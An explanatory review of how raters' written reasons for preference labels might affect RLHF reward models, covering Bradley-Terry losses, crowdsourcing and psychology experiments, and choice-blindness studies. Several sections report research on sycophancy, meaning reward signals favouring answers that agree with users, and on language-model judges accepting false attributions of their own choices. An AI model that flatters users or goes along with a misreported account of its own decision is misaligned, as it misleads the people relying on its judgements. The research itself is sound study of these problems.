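# Raters' written reasons for preference labels and their effect on learned reward scores

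## How preference labels become a reward score, and where a written reason could enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their outputs. A rater compares two outputs for the same prompt and records which one is better. A second model, the reward model, learns from thousands of these choices to give any output a score, and the developers then train the language model towards outputs that score highly. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert describes RLHF as a method for questions with no right answer to check against, such as which poem is better or which tone is kinder.

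Some developers also ask raters to write down why they made each choice. The recorded choice is the preference label, and the written reason is the rationale. Of the two, the standard method uses only the label to train the reward model. The rationale can affect the score only if someone builds a way to use it, or if having to write it changes what the rater chooses.

### What a rater records

NVIDIA has published open datasets that contain both preference labels and raters' written reasons. For the first, described in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters read a prompt and two outputs and scored each output on five-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. They then picked one of seven options. Six indicate which output is better and by how much (slightly better, better or much better). The seventh is for pairs so bad that picking a winner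 is pointless. The team left out a tie option because it wanted raters to look harder at small differences. Raters also wrote the reason for their choice in a free-text box.

The guidelines for raters include sample rationales, which the guideline writers composed as models to follow. One sample compares two correct explanations of photosynthesis, the first slightly better than the second. The reasons given are that "the style and formatting of the better response is preferred" and that this response has more facts. Raters' own rationales in the dataset average about a hundred words. For the successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) kept the seven options and asked raters for one or two sentences, 10 to 50 words in all.

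A label usually combines several people's judgments. In both datasets, three to five raters judged each pair independently. The teams kept the three scores closest to one another, averaged them and rounded the result, so scores of 1, 2 and 2 became a 2. They discarded pairs on which even those three scores differed by more than two points, and they did not train on pairs whose average rounded to zero. Each pair then has a single score and up to three written reasons, which may disagree. Lambert notes that many developers go further and keep only which output won.

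### From the label to a score

A scalar reward model is a language model with a different last layer. At each token (a word or piece of a word) a language model computes a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and the last layer converts that list into a score for every possible next token. To build the reward model, developers replace this layer with a small one that has a single output. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-3 for InstructGPT. The resulting model takes a prompt x and one response y, and the number it produces at the last token is the reward, r(x, y).

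No rater ever supplies such a number, so training has to get it out of comparisons. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 which treats each item as having a hidden strength. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the training loss from it. The probability that a rater prefers one output to the other is the sigmoid of the difference between their rewards, where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then makes the choices that raters actually recorded as probable as possible, which means minimising, over all pairs,

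`loss = -log sigmoid( r(x, y_chosen) - r(x, y_rejected) )`

Suppose the model currently gives the chosen output a score of 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, its sigmoid is 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. Because the model already scores the chosen output higher, the gradient on the score difference is fairly small, with size 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. If the rater had picked the other output, the loss would have been 1.17 and the gradient would have had size 0.69, in the opposite direction.

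The loss depends only on the difference between the two outputs' rewards. Adding 100 to the reward of every output for a prompt doesn't change the loss, so the absolute level of the scores is arbitrary. The best reward model in Wang and colleagues' HelpSteer2-Preference gave scores between −33.5 and about 2.7 on a standard benchmark, and an output that scored −15 was as likely to be the chosen one as the rejected one.

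The plain loss also ignores how strongly the rater felt. The HelpSteer2-Preference team therefore tried a variant that multiplies it by the recorded strength m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

`loss = -m * log sigmoid( r(x, y_chosen) - r(x, y_rejected) )`

Multiplying the loss by the strength m makes it 0.37, 0.74 or 1.11 in the example, which is much like including the stronger comparisons two or three times in the data. An older variant, which Meta used for its Llama 2 models, subtracts m inside the sigmoid instead. This trains the model to separate the two scores by a distance that grows with m, and it can give a correct ranking a high loss. At a difference of 0.8 and a strength of 3, the loss is 2.31. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, models trained from scratch scored 92.7 on the benchmark RewardBench with the multiplied loss and 91.5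 with either the subtracted version or the unweighted loss. They chose among saved checkpoints by their score on that same benchmark, so a gap of 1.2 points is weak evidence that weighting by strength helps.

### Two raters, one update

Two raters might compare two answers to a question about a drug's side effects. Output A warns that the evidence is thin and then lists three effects. Output B lists one effect without any caveat. Both raters pick A, but they disagree about the warning. The first writes that A is better because it admits what nobody knows. The second writes that the warning is a nuisance but that A covers more effects.

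Both raters record "A is better". If the model currently scores A at 1.2 and the other output at 0.4, both comparisons have a loss of 0.37 and the same gradient, so they change the model's weights in the same way. The loss depends only on the prompt, the two outputs, which of them won and perhaps the strength of the preference. As long as the labels stay fixed, changing the text of either rationale has no effect on training or the learned scores under the standard method.

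The reward model can still learn what raters value from their choices. If the first rater consistently prefers cautious answers over hundreds of pairs, the scores will come to favour caution. This works only if the data include pairs that separate caution from other possible reasons for the preference, such as a cautious answer with few facts against a blunt one with many. If the more cautious answer always contains more facts too, more labels of the same kind will not show which quality mattered to the rater.

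### What counts as a leak

A leak is the difference between the reward a model learns with the text and the reward it learns from the same labels without it. The word implies nothing about intent, and several research groups have worked hard to produce one. Since the absolute level of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary, the comparison has to be between score differences:

`leak = [r_text(x, A) - r_text(x, B)] - [r_labels(x, A) - r_labels(x, B)]`

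If the model trained on labels alone scores A 0.8 higher than B, and the model trained on labels and rationales scores A 1.1 higher, the leak on this pair is the difference, 0.3. It raises the predicted probability that a rater prefers A from 0.69 to 0.75.

The two training runs have to match in every other respect, which is hard to do. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which three annotators made blind choices between matched pairs of trajectories (recorded runs of an agent). At one setting, adding supervision from reasons to the preference loss raised the annotators' preference rate from 33.1% to 65.4%. Adding a regularisation term instead, with no reasons, raised it to 68.3%, and the full method, which uses both, reached 67.2%. Part of the apparent benefit of reasons may therefore be achievable with a better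 method of training on labels alone.

Asking raters for a reason can also change their labels. A rater who has to justify a choice may look longer at the outputs, or may switch to the one that is easier to defend. The reward model then learns from different labels, even if the developers delete every rationale before training. This is not a leak as defined above, because the effect is entirely in the labels. Testing for it requires comparing labels from raters who had to write reasons with labels from raters who did not, whereas the test for a leak compares two models trained on the same labels.

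Asking raters for a reason may change their labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues from behavioural science that people often construct a preference on the spot from cues in the situation, and a box marked "explain your choice" is such a cue. The position paper analysed two existing datasets but did not test the effect of asking for reasons.

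### Four routes from the text to the score

A generative reward model keeps the language model's last layer, writes an assessment of the two outputs, and ends with a verdict. *CAMEL* (2026) compares this kind with scalar reward models, which are typically efficient and stable but output only a number. A generative model gives a judgement that people can read, but needs more computation for every token it writes. It can also produce a numerical score. In the scheme that *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes, the model writes an explanation and then the letter of the better output, and the reward for A is the log-probability of the letter A at that point. A language model predicts each token from all those before it, so the verdict depends partly on the explanation, and a differently worded explanation of the same pair can give a different score.

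With such models included, there are four places at which a written reason could make a difference.

1. The rater's choice: having to give a reason may lead a rater to pick another output, or another strength, than he or she would otherwise have picked.
2. Conversion to a number: a person or a language model reads the rationale and turns it into a rating or a revised label, on which the reward model then trains in the ordinary way.
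3. An extra training signal: developers keep the label and add to the loss a term computed from the rationale, so that the text shapes the weights of a model that still outputs only a number.
4. Text written at scoring time: a generative reward model writes reasons of its own before each verdict, and developers may have trained that writing on human rationales.

Only the rater's choice falls outside the definition of a leak, because a reason acts there before there is a label. Discarding comparisons because their rationales look careless counts as conversion, since the reviewer has used the text to set the weight of those labels to zero. A generative reward model may write reasons without having learned from any rater's. Developers commonly train these models only on whether the verdict matches the preference label, so no rater's rationale leaks in through that training, however human the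 model's critiques may sound. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnGRICH* that, with only two possible verdicts, a model can reach the right one from an unreliable critique, which the training then reinforces. To correct this, they added human critiques, which they had for 12,000 of their 60,000 comparisons.

### Why a leak may be wanted or unwanted

The case for using written reasons starts with how little information a label contains. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) observe in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* that a plain choice between two outputs conveys at most one bit. A six-step scale of strength raises the maximum to about 2.6 bits, but it only adds how much better an output is, not why. Their example is a robot arm that should learn to pick up a box large enough for toys. In every comparison the large box is red and the small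 one blue, and the user always prefers the large red one. A reward model can fit all of these labels perfectly by scoring redness, a spurious feature, and will then score a small red box above a large blue one. A user who writes "because it picks up the large box" identifies size as the reason, which the labels could not do. In the side-effects example, too, the two raters' disagreement about caution appears only in their rationales.

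Written reasons can mislead a reward model because they are short and selective. A rater with 50 words will name one or two grounds, and a model that learns from the text may discount an unmentioned ground that mattered just as much. An answer's length may also sway a rater who doesn't notice it and attributes the choice to clarity, an error that the label alone would not introduce because it doesn't favor either explanation.

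Raters may also describe the same quality in different words. One rater's "thorough" is another's "long-winded", and a method that works on the words may treat these as separate qualities. Raters' wording may also reflect the guidelines they read as well as the outputs, since guidelines rank the proper grounds for a choice. The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines put instruction following first and correctness second. The choice of rationale matters too. Wang and colleagues selected one rationale per pair at random from the raters whose own choice had matched the overall preference. In the side-effects example, this kind of selection would determine whether the reward model received a rationale that praised caution or one that criticized it, although the label would be the same.

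## Whether being asked for a reason changes the rater's choice

If asking for a reason changes which output some raters pick, the learned scores change too. Suppose 100 raters compare two outputs, A and B, and 60 pick A. A reward model that fits these labels will score A above B by log(60/40), or 0.41, because that difference gives a predicted probability of 0.6 for choosing A. Suppose a second group of 100 has to explain their choices, and 70 pick A. The fitted difference becomes log(70/30), or 0.85, about twice as large. If the developers keep only the majority verdict, both groups produce the same label, and the request matters only on pairs where it changes which output the majority picks.

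Having to explain a choice may make raters more careful, or it may draw them towards the output that is easier to defend. Both could happen to the same rater on different pairs.

### More careful raters

The clearest evidence that raters take more care when asked for a reason comes from research on web search. McDonnell, Lease and colleagues hired people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search topic (*Why Is That Relevant?*, 2016). *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) reports the same experiment at greater length, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

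The team chose 700 pages covering 43 topics and collected five judgements of each page under each task design. In the standard design, workers only picked one of four grades, from "definitely not relevant" to "definitely relevant". In the rationale design, they also copied two or three sentences from the page to support the grade. Both designs paid five cents a page, and the team did not screen workers. The team compared the grades with those of TREC, a long-running evaluation programme for search engines whose assessors had already judged the pages. It did not use the copied excerpts to compute the results, so any difference between the designs must come from asking for excerpts or from which workers stayed to do the task.

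| Measure | No rationale | Rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one judge, relevant or not | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of one judge, three grades | 47% | 64% |
| Accuracy of five judges by majority, relevant or not | 84% | 92% |
| Accuracy of five judges by majority, three grades | 74% | 84% |
| Agreement between judges, relevant or not | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Agreement between judges, three grades | 0.36 | 0.59 |
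| Average time per page, experienced workers | 27 s | 29 s |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement here. It is 0 when judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Accuracy was nearly 90% with three judgements that included rationales, which was higher than with five judgements that did not.

Kutlu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gain. Finding a plausible excerpt for a random answer takes about as much work as doing the job properly, so cheating saves little effort. An excerpt is also easy to check against the page, which makes workers think they are more likely to be caught. Both explanations concern anonymous workers paid by the piece. Trained raters who already take the task seriously are less careless to begin with, so the gain for them could be much smaller.

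Experienced workers, those who completed at least 20 tasks, made up 8% of the workforce and produced about half of the judgements. When asked for a rationale, they spent only two seconds longer per page on average, and some of that time must have gone to copying the excerpt. That is surprisingly little if closer reading caused the 15-point rise in accuracy. The authors guess that both tasks take the same mental effort once a worker knows them, and that the rationale merely makes the thinking explicit. This explains the similar times better than it explains the rise in accuracy.

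Selection may account for some of the rise in accuracy. Workers on such a marketplace can look at a task and leave. The two designs paid the same, but newcomers took longer on the one with rationales, so people in a hurry may have avoided it or given up. The team checked whether experience explained the result, using the 43% of the data left after a later loss. Both designs had a similar mix of experienced and inexperienced workers, and accuracy rose from 61.5% to 74.7% among inexperienced workers and from 63% to 78.5% among experienced ones. Experience is therefore an unlikely explanation, but conscientious newcomers may still have been more willing to stay than careless ones.

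The figures are also hard to reconcile. Judges who are each right 65% of the time can reach an agreement of 0.61 only if they make largely the same mistakes, and a vote among five such judges should then be right well under 84% of the time. The direction of the effect is therefore more believable than its exact size. A pilot with 70 pages gives the direction some further support, since it showed essentially the same trends. The pilot also showed how much "accuracy" depends on the reference answers, because the workers agreed with one another and with an author who judged the pages blind, but not with the official grades. The team never found out why, and used a different TREC collection for the main study.

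Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018) scaled the rationale design up to roughly 25,000 judgements in *Crowd vs. Expert*. Discarding judgements whose excerpts overlapped little with those of other workers had raised accuracy in the first experiment, but it lowered accuracy in this larger study.

### When the reason is free text

Raters of AI outputs usually give reasons in their own words, which a program can't check by searching for them in the output. Crowdsourcing results for free-text reasons are less encouraging than those for excerpts. In *Revolt*, Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) had workers label images, justify their labels where they disagreed with others, and then review one another's explanations. According to Kutlu and colleagues, asking for the justifications alone didn't raise accuracy. Kutlu and colleagues attribute the difference to the form of the request, because asking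 for an excerpt makes workers more accountable than giving them an open text box.

*MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) reports a larger gain, but it came from reading another person's argument. Workers decided whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a given place, a question with surprisingly intricate rules. Some then explained their answers in a text box, while others saw an explanation for the opposite answer and could change their minds. Individual accuracy rose from 58% to 78% when workers read arguments from people the system had selected for the complexity of their explanations. In an early prototype without that selection, almost as many workers gave up a right answer after reading a bad argument as corrected a wrong one.

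The web-search team found a similar benefit from a second reader. A reviewer who saw the first worker's grade and excerpt corrected 82% of the wrong grades and introduced no new errors. To get this benefit, a developer has to pay someone to read the rationales.

### What dataset builders claim

Builders of preference datasets often describe required reasons as quality control. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) write that having to give reasons makes raters weigh context and trade-offs more carefully, which makes their labels more reliable. They credit this finding to NVIDIA's HelpSteer work. But HelpSteer asks every rater for a reason, so it has no comparison group to show whether the requirement improves labels. The claim is still plausible, and the web-search experiment gives it some indirect support.

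Asking raters for reasons does not eliminate disagreement. For a creative-writing benchmark, Wang and colleagues had three annotators label each of 350 examples and list their reasons as separate points backed by evidence. The annotators still disagreed on 143 examples (41%), which were dropped, leaving 207. They might have disagreed on more if they had not given reasons, but testing that would have required a second set of annotators who gave none.

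*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) recorded how raters read, which gives some idea of what greater care might look like. Three of its 300 raters judged each of 1,000 pairs of AI responses, shown in blurred text that became legible only under the mouse pointer. After each choice, they picked a reason from a short list, such as "More Accurate" or "More Concise". Raters re-read something in 54% of trials, and agreement between raters was higher when they re-read. Agreement was lower when reading times were longer, probably because hard pairs take longer. So if asking for a reason slows raters down, the extra time alone does not show that their labels are better.

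Raters re-read the response they went on to choose in 38.4% of trials, and the rejected one in 25.4%. de Langis and colleagues interpret this as a final check before submitting. Raters could also be looking for support for a decision they have more or less made, and the data cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Because everyone in the study had to pick a reason, it also cannot show whether being asked for one encouraged the re-reading.

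### Choices that are easier to explain

The case against asking raters for reasons rests on older psychology research. In *Thinking Too Much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had students taste and rate strawberry jams. Students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam gave ratings that agreed less with those of expert tasters than did the ratings of students who did not.

Wilson and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, let students choose a poster to take home and asked them some weeks later how they felt about it. This avoided relying on expert opinion, which is a debatable standard for matters of taste. Students who had thought about their reasons before choosing were more likely to pick a humorous poster over a reproduction of a painting, and they were later less satisfied with their choice.

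Under the proposed mechanism, people asked for reasons think of whatever is easiest to put into words, treat these points as a fair sample of what they feel, and adjust their preference to match. It is easier to say that a poster is funny than to say what is appealing about a Monet. Similarly, a rater comparing two letters of condolence might find one warmer, have trouble pointing to a phrase that makes it so, and choose the other because it is "better organised". Sample rationales in the guidelines could strengthen this tendency by giving raters ready-made reasons, such as formatting or the number of facts.

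It is unclear how far Wilson's findings apply to ratings of AI outputs. Many comparisons depend on something easy to state, such as a wrong date or an ignored instruction, and looking for reasons should help a rater notice it. The risk that looking for reasons will distort the choice is greatest for tone, humour and style. The students in both of Wilson's experiments considered their reasons before they settled on a preference, whereas a rater who explains a choice already made has less opportunity to be swayed. AI raters also don't live with the output they chose, so developers seldom learn whether a rater would regret the choice.

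In the web-search study, "relevant" was also easier to justify than "not relevant", because one sentence could prove that a page was relevant but no excerpt could prove that the rest of the page contained nothing useful. Some workers who wanted to mark a page as not relevant therefore entered "N/A" as their excerpt. Kutlu and colleagues considered asking for excerpts only when a worker judged a page relevant, but decided against it because "not relevant" would then have been the quicker answer, which they worried could influence workers' choices. Requiring an excerpt for every judgment may instead have biased workers towards "relevant", and the overall accuracy figures would not reveal this.

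### Preferences made on the spot

Asking raters for reasons can change their preferences most when those preferences are not settled beforehand, as with the preferences formed on the spot that Ghafouri and colleagues describe. They distinguish these constructed preferences from non-attitudes, where the person has no preference and gives an answer because the task requires one.

Their evidence comes from two datasets in which people gave scores from 0 to 100. One is PRISM, in which people rated chatbot replies. Among pairs of near-identical items rated by the same person, 20% differed in score by at least 15 points. The team examined 44 of these cases in which the prompt and reply were identical, and classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One person scored the same exchange of hellos 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye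 West is a good role model, which could be seen as balanced or evasive. The team selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the proportions apply only to unstable ratings.

In the second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. When the team removed the raters who scored similar prompts least consistently, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that averaged 13 points lower than those of the more consistent half, so removing them raised the scores instead of just reducing noise. Part of this gap may come from the scale, because a rater who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

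The flips show that the choice of raters can decide many labels, but not that the remaining verdicts were right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. The 18.6% measures the effect of removing raters, not of asking them for reasons. Asking for reasons might affect the two kinds of instability differently. Someone who clicks at random on an exchange of hellos might pay more attention if they had to explain their choice, or might make up a reason for a preference they don't have. The person who wavered over the Kanye West answer might settle on "balanced" or "evasive", depending on which word came to mind first.

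Greater consistency would be weak evidence that asking for reasons had improved the labels. If every rater asked for a reason began to favour the longer answer because length is easy to point to, they would agree with one another more, each would be more consistent over time, and their choices would be easier for a reward model to predict. The web-search experiment could partly rule this out because it had outside grades for comparison, which most preference data lacks.

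### An experiment that could decide between them

None of the studies above assigns raters of AI outputs at random to give or not give a reason, and none varies whether the reason comes before or after the choice. An experiment could do both with four groups that judge the same pairs:

1. Raters only choose.
2. Raters choose, cannot go back, and then explain.
3. Raters explain which output is better and why, and then record the choice.
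4. Raters write a summary of both outputs, about as long as a rationale, and then choose.

The experiment includes a group that writes summaries because any writing task makes people spend longer on the text. If summaries change the choices as much as reasons do, the cause is attention rather than justification. After the first pair, raters in the group that explains afterwards know they will be asked for reasons and can start collecting them while they read. To isolate the effect of order, the experimenters could give no advance notice of the question and compare only each rater's first choice. First choices in the group that explains afterwards should then match those of raters who never explain, and any gap would point to a fault in the experiment.

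Raters should accept the job before they learn which group they are in, all groups should earn the same per hour, and the analysis should report how many raters quit in each group. These precautions address the selection problem in the web-search study.

In some pairs, one output should contain a planted error that a careful reader would catch, such as a sum that doesn't add up. If writing reasons makes raters more careful, those who write them should choose the correct output more often. Other pairs should set an advantage that is easy to name against one that is hard to name, such as a tidy bulleted answer against a plainer one with a better tone. If raters who explain their choices pick the bulleted answer more often, that would suggest they pick what is easy to defend. It wouldn't prove this, because bullets may be what people value once they think about it. As in the poster experiment,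 the researchers could have raters use the chosen output for a real task and ask them a few weeks later which one they would rather have had. Asking raters to defend their original choice wouldn't work instead, because people sometimes defend a choice they never made (choice blindness).

A manageable sample of about 1,560 raters per group, each making one choice, would give an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 55% in how often raters pick the bulleted answer, at the usual 5% significance level. Having each rater make more choices would reduce the number of raters needed, but less than proportionally, because one person's choices resemble each other. This shift would raise the bulleted answer's fitted score by 0.20 relative to the other answer's. Training a separate reward model on each group's labels, with the written reasons removed, would then show whether the difference also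 appears on new pairs.

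## What raters' reasons say, and whether they are the real grounds of the choice

When developers train a reward model on raters' reasons as well as their labels, a reason that wasn't the real basis for the choice can lead the model to learn to reward the wrong thing. Raters can give such reasons without lying, because people often don't know what swayed them but still give a reason when asked.

### What raters write

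Wang and colleagues gave the HelpSteer2-Preference raters sample rationales and asked them to call the outputs "@Response 1" and "@Response 2", but gave them little other guidance on how to write their own. The published corpus contains 24,698 rationales, or 2.7 per pair, averaging four sentences and about 480 characters. About half contain the word "because". Nearly all (98%) mention both outputs, so raters were mostly comparing the two.

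Most rationales open with the verdict. In 57.6% it appears only in the first sentence, in 27.5% in both the first and the last, and in 7.3% only in the last. In the remaining 7.6%, raters never say which output is better overall. Some list strengths and weaknesses, some compare single aspects, and some claim that the outputs are equally good, although the seven options did not include a tie. The team excluded these rationales because it wanted a format a program could parse and didn't trust a language model to supply the missing verdicts. These reasons are practical, but the exclusion removes some raters who had no preference, so the corpus makes raters look a little more decided than they were.

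The team analysed 6,618 rationales, one per pair, to find out what they discuss. It picked out keywords from the 500 most frequent words, such as "accurate", "missing" and "incorrect" for correctness, and counted the rationales that used them. It also asked a language model, Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct, a series of yes-or-no questions about each rationale, such as whether it discussed the correctness or completeness of the outputs.

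| Topic | Share by keyword | Share by language model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 11.0% | 77.5% |
| Correctness | 12.9% | 61.4% |
| Coherence | 3.5% | 30.3% |
| Verbosity | 4.0% | 23.6% |
| Complexity | 0.6% | 8.0% |
| Stylistic factors, such as friendliness | not counted | 5.9% |
| Sycophantic factors, such as agreeing with the user | not counted | 1.4% |

The two methods' figures differ by a factor of five to thirteen. Wang and colleagues attribute the low keyword counts to the short word list. The language model's figures may be too high, at least for helpfulness, because it is hard to compare two answers without discussing their "helpfulness or understanding", the phrase used in the question. Both methods rank helpfulness and correctness highest and complexity lowest, and this ranking is easier to trust than the percentages.

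The task partly influenced even the ranking. Raters had just scored both outputs on the first five of these topics, so the categories were fresh in their minds. The guidelines also told them to penalise unnecessary length and to prefer the shorter answer when the outputs tied on everything else, so some complaints about length may only reflect those instructions.

### Influences that raters rarely mention

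The stylistic and sycophantic factors come from an earlier study that inferred raters' grounds from their choices alone. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic published in 2022. They had GPT-4 judge which response in each pair was more truthful, more friendly, more concise and so on, for 23 features in all. They then fitted a model that predicts the rater's choice from these judgements:

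`P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid( w1*f1 + w2*f2 + ... + w23*f23 )`

Each f is 1 if A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each w is the weight of that feature in raters' choices. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a weighted sum of the features as the reward. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data (roughly 72%).

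No single feature shifted a response's probability of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, from 50% to 56%, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.24. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, even when the team left out a sixth of the data at a time or hid one of the other features from the model, although authoritativeness sometimes had a stronger effect. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

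NVIDIA's raters rarely mention agreement or assurance. Most of the 1.4% of rationales that cite sycophantic factors are about matching the user's writing style. Raters mention agreement with views the user had stated in only 0.3% of rationales (about 20 out of 6,618), and with views the user had implied in 0.03% (two rationales). They mention authoritativeness in 0.3%. Wang and colleagues take the low figures as a sign that their guidance kept raters focused on substance. But raters may also be influenced by agreement and assurance without saying so, either because they don't notice the influence or because it would look like a poor reason.

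The comparison cannot settle this, because the raters, the data and the instructions all differed. The crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF picked the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. NVIDIA's raters, recruited through the data-labelling company Scale AI, judged different prompts and outputs. Their guidelines required them to look up facts they were unsure of and to prefer a response that challenges a false premise. They may have been less swayed by agreement with the user than the HH-RLHF crowdworkers were.

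The percentages also measure different things. A shift from 50% to 56% means that when one response agrees more with the user, that agreement decides about six choices in a hundred. If a third of all pairs differed in this way, candid raters would name agreement as the deciding reason in about 2% of their rationales. That is still several times 0.3%, but the gap is much smaller than one would expect between a leading predictor of choices and a reason that almost nobody gives.

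Raters who prefer an agreeable answer and call it "more accurate" may also be giving their real reason. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) graded how far responses in three preference datasets validated the user, and whether the user's claim deserved it. In HH-RLHF, the preferred response was more validating in 35.5% of comparisons and less validating in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 14.5 points where the user had made a valid factual claim, but only 3.4 points where the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. Much of what Sharma and colleagues measured may therefore be a preference for answers that agree with users who are right.

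The same invalid moral and interpersonal claims produced a margin of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on chatbots' answers. In Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values, the margin was −2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute part of the variation to what each project asked its raters to do, which makes it more plausible that NVIDIA's raters had little sycophancy to report.

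A better test would be to fit the feature model to the HelpSteer2-Preference labels themselves and look only at raters who never mention a given feature. If that feature still predicted their choices, they would be leaving out something that mattered to them, or something closely correlated with what did.

### Reasons for choices that nobody made

Psychologists have doubted people's accounts of their own choices since at least Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but no one mentioned position, and they explained their choice by citing differences that did not exist. In the best-known reply, *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Ericsson and Simon argued that people can accurately report what they had in mind during a task if asked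 promptly, and that they go wrong mainly when asked about causes they never attended to. A rater who has just spotted a wrong date can probably report it, but may not know that an answer's position on the screen affected the choice.

In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters preferred the second output slightly more often than the first (41.6% of pairs versus 36.5%). Wang and colleagues suggest that the output read last may leave a stronger impression, or that stronger models may have written more of the second outputs. Their content analysis had no category for position. de Langis and colleagues found no imbalance by position in their reading study, which shuffled the order on every trial.

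Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested more directly whether people give false reasons, by asking them to choose between two faces and then secretly swapping the chosen one for the other. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had not made. The main objection to this work on choice blindness is that some people notice the swap without saying so. Grassi and colleagues (2025) found signs of this when they measured people's pupils.

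Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the method to comparisons of AI outputs. Fifty people recruited online each judged 20 pairs from HH-RLHF. After half of the choices, a new page showed participants a single response under a heading describing it as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify the choice. On four trials per person, 200 in all, the page showed the response they had rejected. The page carried no A or B label, and participants could not look back at the pair.

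Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people never objected. Wu then compared each justification with both responses.

| What the participant wrote | Number of swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| That this was not the response they had chosen | 18 | 9.0% |
| Reasons that fitted the response they had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fitted the swapped response | 42 | 21.0% |
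| Remarks too vague to match either response | 71 | 35.5% |

In one pair, both responses explained why people call Lucifer the morning star. A participant chose the response that linked the devil with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other response, which describes Lucifer as a planet, and the participant defended it as specific and accurate because it mentions how bright the object is. Another participant praised further details about what Columbus wanted to do, which appeared only in the response originally chosen, not the one on the page. Some remarks were vague, such as "Good response. I like it".

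Participants clearly defended the rejected response with its own content in only 21% of swaps, so the 91% is not the share of invented reasons. Of the 111 justifications that were neither objections nor vague remarks, 69 (62%) still described the response the participant had originally chosen. Wu interprets these as implicit memory, but some participants may also have written from memory without reading the page closely. Either way, these justifications carried information about the original choice, although a justification can describe the chosen response correctly without giving the actual reason for choosing it.

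Failing to object also doesn't show that a participant missed the swap, since nine who never objected described it in a questionnaire afterwards. The language models that coded the objections counted participants as not having noticed if they only criticised the response on the page. Many of the choices were probably weak to begin with, as participants agreed with the original HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, not far above chance.

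Wu argues that covert detection makes no difference to training, since platforms record only the choice. It does matter for rationales, because someone who notices a swap and plays along is knowingly making up a reason. That reason is not evidence of how well people know the grounds of their real choices.

The experiment shows that people can give a plausible rationale for a choice they did not make, but it does not measure how often this happens in ordinary rating work, where outputs are not swapped and raters can often see both while they write. It also shows that such rationales are hard to spot, since justifications of unnoticed swaps did not differ from genuine ones in length or timing.

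Wu ran a similar test on fifteen language models acting as judges. Each model chose a response and explained why, then the experimenter calmly attributed the opposite choice to it and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false attribution at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0%. When the models first gave a letter without reasons, four of them accepted the false attribution significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. These models apparently relied on their written reasons as a record of their choices. The human participants had no such record, because they wrote their reasons after the swap.

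### How much label error a reward model tolerates

A rater's false rationale doesn't affect a reward model trained only on the preference labels, but an arbitrary choice can. Wu trained two reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (two billion), on HH-RLHF after flipping 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels at random. The average score difference between preferred and rejected responses fell by half when about 16% of the labels were wrong for DeBERTa and about 33% for Gemma.

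Accuracy, the share of test pairs that the model ranks correctly, fell only slightly. For DeBERTa it dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, by 2.5 points with 20%, and by 4.5 points with 30%. An example using the Bradley-Terry model shows why. Suppose 80% of raters prefer A to B. The fitted score difference is log(80/20), or 1.39. If a random fifth of the labels are flipped, A wins only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the recorded comparisons, and the difference shrinks by almost half, to log(68/32), or 0.75. The model still ranks A above B, which is all that accuracy measures.

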